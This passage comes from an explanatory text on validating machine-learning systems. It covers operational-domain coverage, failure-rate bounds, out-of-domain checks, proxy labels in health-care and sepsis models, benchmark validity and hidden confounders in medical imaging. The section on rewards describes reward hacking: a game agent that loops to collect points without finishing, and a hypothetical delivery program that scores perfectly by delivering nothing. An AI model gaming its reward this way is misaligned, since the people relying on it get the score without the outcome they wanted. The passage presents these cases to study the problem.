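$$\binom{10}{2} \times 5^2 = 45 \times 25 = 1{,}125.$$

The number of tests is smaller still, because each test sets all ten factors and so covers 45 pairs. At least 25 tests are necessary, and fewer than 50 are enough if they are chosen well.

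If the car passes all the pairwise tests, it has handled child pedestrians at least once in fog and at least once at dusk, each time with some setting of the other eight factors. This is useful evidence. In conventional software, one or two settings are often enough to trigger a fault, and pairwise tests find such faults well.

But the car may never have been tested with a child in fog at dusk. There are 15,000 combinations of three levels, and 40 tests can include at most 4,800 of them. A learned detector's output depends on all the pixels together, not on separate code for fog, so three mild difficulties can combine to cause a failure that no two of them would. Each level also covers many different images. One success with a child in fog is little evidence that the detector will recognize another child in fog, such as one wearing a grey coat.

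Pairwise coverage also doesn't give a failure rate, because the engineers chose the tests for variety, and rare conditions appear in them far more often than on the road. And the count of 1,125 covers only the ten factors that someone listed.

The same arithmetic applies to training data. EASA suggests dividing the input space into boxes, one for each combination of levels, and counting the examples in each. A dataset of one million images would leave at least 8.7 million of the 9.8 million boxes empty. EASA also suggests projecting the data onto two or three dimensions and looking for empty regions. This can reveal large gaps, but it can also hide them, just as a hollow ball casts the same shadow as a solid one.

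Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, interpret EASA's guidelines as requiring proof that the ODD has no critical gaps. With ten factors, counting boxes cannot provide that proof. EASA asks for less in Issue 02's discussion of methods, where it expects developers to assess completeness case by case, using several tools and a good deal of expert judgement. Experts have to decide which of the empty boxes matter.

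### What a run of successes shows

Random testing answers a different question, namely how often the system fails. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence, the engineers need enough trials to make this chance at most 5%:

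$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives 2,995 trials, or about 3,000. This bound is much tighter than the general margin for a held-out test, about 2.5 percentage points for 3,000 examples, because it uses the fact that no failures occurred. If one failure occurs in 3,000 trials, the bound rises to about 1 in 630.

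The formula does not contain the number of factors, so the bound holds for a domain with ten factors or ten thousand. But it applies only to the distribution that supplied the trials, so random trips do not replace coverage tests. Suppose that one trip in 1,000 takes place in fog. Three thousand random trips would then include about three foggy ones, and three successes are compatible with a failure rate in fog of up to 63%. If the company moves the car to a valley where one trip in ten is foggy, the same car with the same test record could have an overall failure rate above 6%.

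The independence of trials is also easy to overestimate. Three thousand frames from one drive show the same street and the same few pedestrians, so they count as far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. After retraining, developers strictly have to start counting again, because the earlier results came from testing the old predictor.

This method alone cannot practically demonstrate very low failure rates. Supporting civil aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours would require about three billion hours without such an error, or more than 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft. Engineers have to add other evidence, such as proofs about parts of the system, independent backups and separate tests for the conditions that worry them most. They can use an ODD to decide which conditions to sample separately. For example, three thousand trials in fog support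 a claim about fog, as long as the fog in the tests resembles the fog on the road.

### Checking inputs while the system runs

Testing beforehand cannot keep a car inside its ODD. ISO 34503 therefore describes how the car or a human dispatcher compares the ODD with the *current operational domain*, which is the conditions around the car at that moment. If the car is about to leave its ODD, it should slow down, hand over to a person or bring itself to a safe stop. It also needs to forecast the exit, because a warning is too late if the car is already in a flooded underpass.

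The most direct check is to measure each stated condition. For example, a self-driving car can measure rain with a sensor, get the road type from a map, and compare both with the stated limits. This works only for conditions the car can detect, so excluding ice from the operating conditions has no effect if the car cannot detect ice.

*Out-of-domain detection* instead looks at the predictor's input as a whole and measures how unusual it is. In one simple version, a neural network turns an image *x* into a list of numbers φ(*x*), and the program finds the distance to the nearest training image:

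$$s(x) = \min_i \lVert \varphi(x) - \varphi(x_i) \rVert.$$

If *s*(*x*) exceeds a threshold, the program raises an alarm. Developers choose the threshold using ordinary images held out from training. Suppose they set it so that 1% of those images cause a false alarm. With a camera that takes ten images a second, the program would then raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. If one image in 10,000 is outside the domain and the check catches 90% of these, fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more images from outside the domain.

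The check would flag television static, and perhaps a snowstorm if the training data contained no snow. It is much weaker for cases that look ordinary. The numbers in φ(*x*) mostly reflect differences that helped the network during training, so two scenes may have similar values of φ(*x*) even though they require different behaviour. In Tempe, the road, the darkness, the woman and the bicycle were each unremarkable, but the designers had failed to provide for her path across the road.

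If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same, someone has to check the outcomes to detect the change, because the inputs alone cannot reveal it. Suppose the fruit wholesaler switches to a variety of pear that spoils faster. The rule still receives inputs such as five warm hours, but the pears are now more likely to have spoiled after that time.

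An input check can cause problems even when it works as intended. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand to study a Google system that checks photographs of the retina for eye disease. The system rejected poor-quality photographs, a sensible precaution against unreliable grades. In the first six months, it rejected about 21% of 1,838 images.

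Many of the clinics took the photographs in rooms they could not darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the images were dim. Nurses sometimes thought they could read a rejected image themselves. A patient without a usable image had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey for someone who might be healthy. Slow internet connections also delayed the screening.

The system's rejection of images outside its domain was technically correct, but many clinics could not reliably take photographs good enough for it to accept. As a result, about a fifth of the images did not lead to faster screening, however accurate the predictor was on the rest. The developers could have discovered the dark-room problem before launch by visiting the clinics with a draft of the ODD.

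### Whether an open world can be described

ISO states that no practical ODD will cover every attribute or event that a car may encounter. A natural objection is that an ODD therefore gives false confidence, because failures will come from whatever it leaves out.

An ODD can cover a vast number of situations without listing them, as "roads with a limit of at most 50 km/h" does. Under the default rules of ISO 34503, the company is also answerable for situations on those roads that it never imagined. This answers the objection about cases but leaves a harder one about factors. A description helps engineers design tests only if it mentions the factors that make a difference, and they may not know which ones do.

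A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a factor of this kind. Traffic lights went out across much of the city, and Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the streets. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had passed more than 7,000 of them that day. However, the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm a decision. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

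The designers had provided for unlit traffic lights, but not adequately for a large number of them at the same time. The request for confirmation, a precaution for doubtful cases, became the bottleneck. A test of one car at one junction would have missed this problem, and so would a pairwise test of weather, light and road type, because neither included the state of the whole fleet.

Waymo announced that it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This illustrates the usual reply to the objection, which is that engineers treat the boundary as provisional and revise it when something fails. ISO likewise expects developers to add and remove conditions as they work. Bennaceur and colleagues search for failures in simulation, which gives engineers a systematic way to make such revisions before anyone gets hurt.

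Adding missing conditions after failures works better the sooner those failures occur. If an unforeseen condition causes trouble once in 100,000 trips, a fleet of cars that makes 10,000 trips a day will encounter the problem about every ten days, and its engineers can soon add the missing factor. A wholesaler with ten lorry trips a day would wait 27 years on average. Operators of large fleets therefore learn about their domains faster, but their cars share the same software, so a condition that affects a whole city can stop many of them at once.

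Revision also depends on someone noticing the failure. A stopped taxi is obvious, but a missed eye disease may go unnoticed for years. EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask applicants how they will detect changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. For the retinal system, a good answer would include following up some of the patients it had classified as healthy.

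## Outputs: labels, proxies and the quantity that matters

Following up patients is slow and expensive, so developers usually train and test a predictor on labels already in the records. The fruit wholesaler's list of returned crates is another example of such labels.

The *quantity of interest*, written Y\*, is what people would predict if they could measure anything. Here it is the condition of the pears on arrival. The *recorded label*, Y, is what the training data contain, which here is whether the shop sent the crate back. A label that stands in for Y\* is a *proxy*. The *decision* is what someone does with the output, such as holding back a crate.

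Even if the labels are perfect, developers need to think about the loss, which sets how heavily each kind of mistake counts. Suppose that holding back a sound crate costs the wholesaler one unit of money and delivering a spoiled one costs five. If a crate has probability *p* of being spoiled, delivering it costs 5*p* on average and holding it back costs 1 − *p*. The wholesaler should therefore hold back any crate with *p* above 1/6. A developer who counts all mistakes equally would deliver every crate up to *p* = 1/2.

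### Measuring what nobody can observe directly

Social scientists have long measured *constructs*, which are abstractions that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence and social class. They infer a construct from things they can observe, using a *measurement model* that states how the two are connected. Using income to measure socioeconomic status, for example, relies on a crude measurement model that places a wealthy artist with a low income near the bottom. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies social scientists' methods to computer systems that measure constructs such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending.

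A measurement should first of all be repeatable. Jacobs and Wallach mention a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whom a model of this kind scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which measurements mean what people take them to mean and are useful for the purpose. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects, which the wholesaler could check as follows:

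| Aspect | Question about the returned crates |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the returns look plausible as a record of spoilage? |
| Content validity | Do they cover all spoilage and nothing else, such as overordering? |
| Convergent validity | Do they agree with an inspector's findings on the same crates? |
| Discriminant validity | Do they follow something else too closely, such as slow sales? |
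| Predictive validity | Do they go together with other signs of spoilage, such as customers' complaints? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do they support what people know about pears, for instance that more spoil in hot weeks? |
| Consequential validity | What happens once the wholesaler acts on them? |

Errors in labels can be random or systematic, and the two call for different remedies. Jacobs and Wallach use height to explain the difference. Readings from an ordinary ruler are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and their average approaches the true height as the number of readings grows. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. Averaging a million profiles would give a precise figure that is too high, especially for men.

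### Why more data cannot repair a wrong label

Suppose a developer has unlimited data and uses squared error as the loss. The best predictor is then *f*(X) = E[Y | X], the average label among cases with inputs X. The developer would prefer *g*(X) = E[Y\* | X], the average of the quantity of interest. To find the error of *f* against Y\*, split it into two parts:

$$f(X) - Y^* = \big(f(X) - g(X)\big) + \big(g(X) - Y^*\big).$$

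Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and the cross term 2(*f*(X) − *g*(X))(*g*(X) − Y\*). For any given X, the first bracket is a fixed number and the second averages zero, because *g*(X) is the average of Y\*. The cross term therefore vanishes, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-Y^*)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]-\mathbb{E}[Y^* \mid X])^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y^* \mid X)\big].$$

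The last term is the variation in Y\* that the inputs cannot explain, and better inputs can reduce it. The term before it is the squared gap between the average label and the average truth. Collecting more examples does not change this term, because it does not depend on the sample size. If the errors in the labels average zero for every X, the gap is zero and the labels are merely noisy.

Suppose the wholesaler wants to predict how many kilograms of pears arrive spoiled, and to send spare fruit with any delivery where the prediction is above 8 kg. Half the deliveries go to supermarkets and half to corner shops. After eight warm hours, both kinds of shop find 10 kg of spoiled pears on average, with a variance of 4. The labels are the shops' claims for refunds. Supermarket staff estimate the weight by eye, which adds an error with mean zero and variance 9. Corner shops weigh the spoiled pears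 exactly but claim for only 60% of them, because they sell the rest cheaply for jam.

| | Supermarkets | Corner shops |
|---|---|---|
| Average spoiled fruit | 10 kg | 10 kg |
| Prediction with unlimited data | 10 kg | 6 kg |
| Squared error against the claims | 13 | 1.44 |
| Squared error against the spoiled fruit | 4 | 20 |

The learned average is typically off by about 0.36 kg with 100 supermarket records and by 0.036 kg with 10,000. More records from corner shops only bring the prediction closer to 6 kg, which is 4 kg too low. The overall error, measured against the spoiled fruit, is 12, and the wrong label accounts for 8 of that.

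A held-out test would be misleading here, because it compares predictions with the claims. The predictor would score best on the corner shops, which get no spare fruit even though they lose as many pears as the supermarkets. Removing the type of shop from the inputs would not solve the problem, because the prediction would then be 8 kg for every shop, 2 kg too low, and no shop would get spare fruit.

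### Health-care cost in place of need

US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product, which predicted each patient's future health-care costs on the assumption that the most expensive patients need the most help. According to slides on the study from SCAN Health Plan, an insurer, the software was applied to 70 million patients a year.

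The researchers had the risk scores and medical records of patients at a large teaching hospital, so they could compare the predictions with illness as well as with cost. The software predicted costs accurately, but among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. At the score that led to automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions. The reason was that less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

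Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected for extra help. The researchers estimated that this share would have been 46.5% without the disparity, using a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. The simulation relied on illnesses that nobody could have known about when the scores were calculated. When the researchers trained new predictors on the same data, the share of Black patients in the top 3% was 14.1% with cost as the label and 26.7% with the number of active chronic conditions as the label. They also worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients by 84%.

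Changing the label helped, but diagnoses are also proxies. A patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer recorded conditions, so the true disparity may have been larger.

Jacobs and Wallach use this case to show how checking different aspects of validity could have exposed the problem. The scores were related to race in a way that contradicted what people knew about health in the US, which is a failure of discriminant validity. Patients with similar predicted costs also differed in health, which is a failure of predictive validity. Even without data, someone could have objected that costs depend on access to care as well as on illness.

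*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) identifies the product in the study as Optum's ImpactPro and lists it among systems still in use, with health-care costs still the target. The paper relies on published documents, so it may not reflect later changes to the product.

### Which sepsis the Epic model predicted

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and doctors need to treat it quickly. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that gives each patient a new sepsis score every 15 minutes. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

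Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. With alerts for scores of 6 or higher, the model flagged 18% of patients and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

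Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the difference in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute (IHPI). Epic had counted a case as sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, its developers had trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, whereas hospitals wanted to find cases that clinicians had not yet recognised. The Michigan team used a clinical definition closer to those of the health authorities and removed scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic had used the wrong definition, but he did not think it had made a mistake in its analysis.

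The Michigan study cannot show how much of the drop came from the definition, because the hospital and the timing of the scores also changed. Other studies suggest that both the label and the timing matter. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. In another study, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers used only scores from before treatment began.

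Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. With a higher threshold, the model would raise fewer false alarms but miss more cases. The AUC would not change, because it covers all thresholds.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals train on their own records using the Sepsis-3 clinical definition. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions at four health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for the new version and between 0.65 and 0.84 for the old one. The new version did nearly as well on only the scores from before clinicians acted. But at a threshold where it caught 60% of cases, only 13% to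 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Dutta and colleagues then isolated the effect of the definition. They compared the new version's scores for the same 198,494 hospital visits with three official definitions:

| Definition | Main use | Cases of sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

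A hospital could quote any of these figures as the accuracy of its sepsis model. The new label still depends partly on what doctors do. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection, which Wong, Currey and colleagues identified from laboratory cultures and doses of antibiotics. A patient whose infection nobody suspects therefore counts as not having sepsis.

It is less clear whether the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues found one before-and-after study of the original model that reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis. But it identified patients by billing codes, and greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases as sepsis. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first.

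### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan argue that problems like these affect a whole class of systems, which they call *predictive optimisation*. These systems use machine learning to predict a person's future, and the prediction is the basis for decisions about that person. Examples include deciding whom to release before trial, whom to hire and whom to give a loan.

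The argument begins with a minimum condition for legitimacy. Developers promise that these systems are accurate, fair and efficient, and the public has accepted them on that basis. If a system is not what developers promised, the people who use it to exercise power over others are not being truthful about it.

The next premise is that seven flaws arise from the ordinary steps of building such a system:

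- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, in which case extra tuition will not keep her.
- The target differs from the construct, as when arrests stand in for crimes.
- The training data come from a different population. A lender, for instance, only learns whether people repay if it gave them a loan.
- Many social outcomes are hard to predict. A simple formula with two inputs performed almost as well as COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending that used 137.
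- If two groups reoffend at different rates, a score whose stated risks are correct for both groups cannot generally also give them equal rates of false alarms.
- People need a way to challenge decisions, and a proper appeals process uses up much of the time that automation saves.
- People adapt to the system. A proposal to allocate donor kidneys by predicted years of life gained would have given patients less reason to look after their own kidneys, and this was one reason for its rejection.

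Third, Wang and colleagues claim that developers can't fix these flaws without losing what makes the approach attractive. For example, experiments could show how a loan's terms affect repayment, but the lender would have to wait years for the results. They examined eight important systems and found concrete or partial evidence of all seven flaws in each. They conclude that predictive optimisation is illegitimate by default and that developers should have to justify each use.

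One reply to criticism of proxies is that some are good enough and that people can audit them. A life insurer that predicts when customers will die is predicting something very close to what it cares about. Human decision-makers also rely on proxies, often without writing them down, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that formal predictions can make discrimination easier to see. An audit by Obermeyer and colleagues led to a better label.

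The evidence from the eight systems also has limits. Wang and colleagues chose the systems for their impact and wide use. "Partial" evidence could come from a similar system or from their own analysis. Finding flaws in every system does not show how large the flaws are, or whether the people who would otherwise make the decisions do better.

An audit needs measurements of Y\* for at least some cases. The wholesaler could weigh the spoiled pears in 25 corner-shop deliveries and estimate their average to within about 0.8 kg, which is more than enough to reveal a gap of 4 kg. Nobody can do the same for crimes the police never learned about. Jacobs and Wallach point out that comparing two scores based on arrests does not help, because the scores may agree only through a shared flaw. And even a perfect measure of need would not show which patients benefit most from extra help.

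The reply therefore works for some systems but not others, which is compatible with asking developers to justify each one. Wang and colleagues themselves allow exceptions, such as a travel agency that predicts who may want a holiday and sends them advertisements. In the abstract of their 2024 journal version, they argue that predictive optimisation fails "on its own terms" rather than that it is presumptively illegitimate. The practical disagreement is mainly about who must pay for an audit and whether the system may be used before the audit.

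### Benchmark scores and rewards

Developers compare language models using *benchmarks*, sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score is also a proxy, usually for a broad ability such as reasoning. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. For each benchmark, they separated the phenomenon, the task, the metric and the claim. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is to solve school word problems, and its metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key.

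About 78% of the papers defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The review also gives examples of misleading scores. Students take AIME, a mathematics exam, without calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it is therefore a poor guide to how the model will do with larger numbers. Adding more questions from the same source would make the score more precise without fixing this problem. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a special format, so a model could lose marks for formatting even if it reasoned correctly. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the ability to follow a format separately.

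These figures describe what the papers reported, and a benchmark may be valid even if its creators never argued that it was. The reviewers also had to use judgement. When two of them assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Later papers examine more directly whether the scores are valid. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies convergent and discriminant validity to 56 benchmarks. Two tests of reasoning should rank models similarly, and if a reasoning test ranks them exactly as a trivia quiz does, it may mainly measure knowledge. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework of Jacobs and Wallach to language models that grade the answers of other models, a method that 17% of the benchmarks in the review used. If the grading model gives long answers higher grades because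 of their length, the score partly measures length.

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, a *reward function* takes the place of the label. It scores the program's behaviour, and training favours whatever behaviour scores highest. In 2016 OpenAI described a boat-racing game in which players earned points by hitting targets along the course. The trained program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. A wrong reward can therefore do more damage than a wrong label in ordinary prediction, because training searches for behaviour that earns the reward, whether or not it achieves what people want. If the wholesaler rewarded a delivery program for keeping returns low, the program could get a perfect score by delivering no pears. The problem might not show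 up in past records, since they include only deliveries that took place.

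## Hidden variables

A *hidden variable* is a factor that affects the outcome or the data but is missing from the records, such as how ripe the wholesaler's pears were when the growers picked them. A predictor that doesn't account for this factor can pass a held-out test and still fail when someone acts on its predictions or uses the predictor somewhere else.

### Four kinds

In these diagrams, an arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

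| Kind | Diagram | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder (unrecorded common cause) | warm hours ← hot weather → spoiled pears | Hot weather warms the lorry and also ripens the pears on the tree |
| Unrecorded intervention | warm hours → ice → fewer spoiled pears | The driver packs ice around the crates on warm trips |
| Unrecorded selection | warm hours → crate on the list ← ripeness | The driver throws away crates that have gone soft, and the list covers only delivered crates |
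| Unlabelled subgroup | warm hours → spoiled pears ← variety | The list says "pears" for two varieties, and the rarer one softens faster |

Because of the confounder, warm hours would predict spoilage even if the warmth in the lorry did no harm, so the wholesaler might buy a cooling unit that saves hardly any pears. Unrecorded ice makes warm trips look harmless, so the wholesaler may stop paying for the ice that protected the pears. Selection can also make warm trips look harmless, because only firm pears survive a long warm trip and reach the list. With an unlabelled subgroup, a rule can be right on average and still fail for the rarer variety.

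The kinds overlap. A medical treatment is an intervention, for example, and it also divides patients into a treated and an untreated subgroup.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,000 have asthma. Without intensive care, 20% of the asthmatics and 10% of the others would die. The doctors know that asthma is dangerous, so they send every asthmatic, and nobody else, to intensive care, which cuts the asthmatics' death rate to 5%. The records list asthma and deaths but not the care. They show 50 deaths among 1,000 asthmatics and 900 among 9,000 others, so an accurate predictor will rank the asthmatics as the safer group. The ranking will also hold in the held-out test data, because those patients were assigned care in the same way.

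The hospital now uses the predictor to decide whom to send home. The asthmatics go first, and 200 of them die instead of 50. In the usual notation,

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = 0.05, \qquad P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}, do(\text{home})) = 0.20,$$

where *do* marks something that a person brings about, as opposed to something the records happen to show. If the hospital retrained the predictor on these new patients, it would rank asthmatics as high-risk again. They would go back to intensive care, their death rate would fall, and the next retraining would bring back the mistake.

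The numbers are invented, but the problem came up in a real project in the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks gave the best predictions. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. But a program that learned readable rules had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatics usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Asthmatics also often seek care sooner, which Caruana (2017) mentions as another likely factor.

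The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining without asthmatics, but they could not know what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also got prompt care, a network might advise sending them home too. The project therefore chose logistic regression, where anyone can see and change the weight for asthma. The case is evidence only of a danger, because the neural networks never decided a real patient's treatment.

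Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, 46 inputs and a death rate of 10.86%. They used a model that adds up a separate curve *f* for each input and for a few pairs of inputs:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k),$$

where *p* is the probability of death. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above that of the less readable methods they tried. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

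An expert can repair such a model by deleting or redrawing the term for asthma, but deleting it may not be enough. In the invented hospital, the learned term is −0.75, the difference between the log-odds of 5% and 10%. Without it, the model would give asthmatics a risk of 10%, half their true risk at home. The right term is +0.81, but nobody can calculate that from the records, so it has to come from medical knowledge.

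### Hospitals and chest drains in X-rays

A predictor that works on images may pick up a factor that nobody recorded. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's.

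When Zech and colleagues trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai and NIH together, it reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from both, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images. The combined AUC was higher because in about 73% of the pairs it compares, the sick patient was at Mount Sinai and the healthy one at NIH, so ranking patients by hospital puts these pairs in the right order. They also tested a rule that ranked patients only by hospital, without using the images, and its AUC was 0.861.

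The hospital was easy to infer from the pixels, even though it was not among the inputs. Another network identified it for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other parts of the image also contained enough information to identify the hospital. The hospital was a confounder because it affected both the look of the image and the chance of pneumonia.

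To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, they drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall rate of 5% in every set. They trained a network on each:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
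| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal at the hospitals that supplied its training data, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. As the rates diverged, its score rose at those hospitals and fell in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the experiment is strong evidence for the explanation because it changed only the rates.

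Building a separate system for each hospital might not solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell without error whether a portable X-ray came from a ward or the emergency department. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes an unlabelled subgroup in the NIH images. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A radiologist reviewing a network's mistakes noticed that many of the cases it had missed had no drain. He then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found that 80% had a drain. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with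 a drain and 0.77 for those without. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal and a treated one is usually harmless, so the network did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found in two datasets that a network was more confident of a pneumothorax when there was a drain, even in patients without a pneumothorax. This suggests that the drain itself influenced the predictions, although cases with drains might also be easier for some other reason.

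A model can also do badly on a subgroup without any misleading clue. Another network in the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues detected 98.1% of hip fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the cases.

### Whether current medical models still do this

*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six newer models trained on X-rays paired with text, such as radiologists' reports. Five were better at detecting pneumothorax in images with drains than in images without them, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a score suited to rare diseases. The exception, CXR-CLIP, detected pneumothorax no better than chance in another dataset, so its result is weak evidence against this pattern.

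*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) followed up on one of the six, MedCLIP, and found a much smaller gap. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's internal layers, and the final one had an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But the group with drains included 10,494 images without pneumothorax and 1,692 with it. A drain does not help to separate those, so a small gap does not rule out reliance on drains. The drain labels for patients without pneumothorax were also unreliable, since a program had generated them. It had missed a drain in three of the five images that the researchers inspected.

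The problem extends to other models. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) asked a model that handles both images and text to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the main features the model used was wiring, such as pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, which shows that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that every pathology model it tested strongly encoded which medical centre a microscope image of tissue came from. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the centre could be predicted with 93% to 99% accuracy from nine of the ten models it tested. A model can encode a fact without using it, as Sourget and colleagues point out about patients' sex and age. But the pathology models' mistakes were not random, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*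 attributes them to misleading similarities between images from the same centre.

Developers can reduce the effect through further training. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a method that targets differences in tissue stains and scanners. The method raised every model's score by between 0.048 and 0.366 on an index of how far tissue type outweighs medical centre in the model's representation. It works because someone had already identified stains and scanners as the problem.

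### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Two different worlds can produce the same records. In one, asthma really does protect people with pneumonia. In the other, intensive care does all the work:

| | Asthma protects | Intensive care protects |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded deaths, asthmatics | 5% | 5% |
| Recorded deaths, others | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths if asthmatics go home | 5% | 20% |

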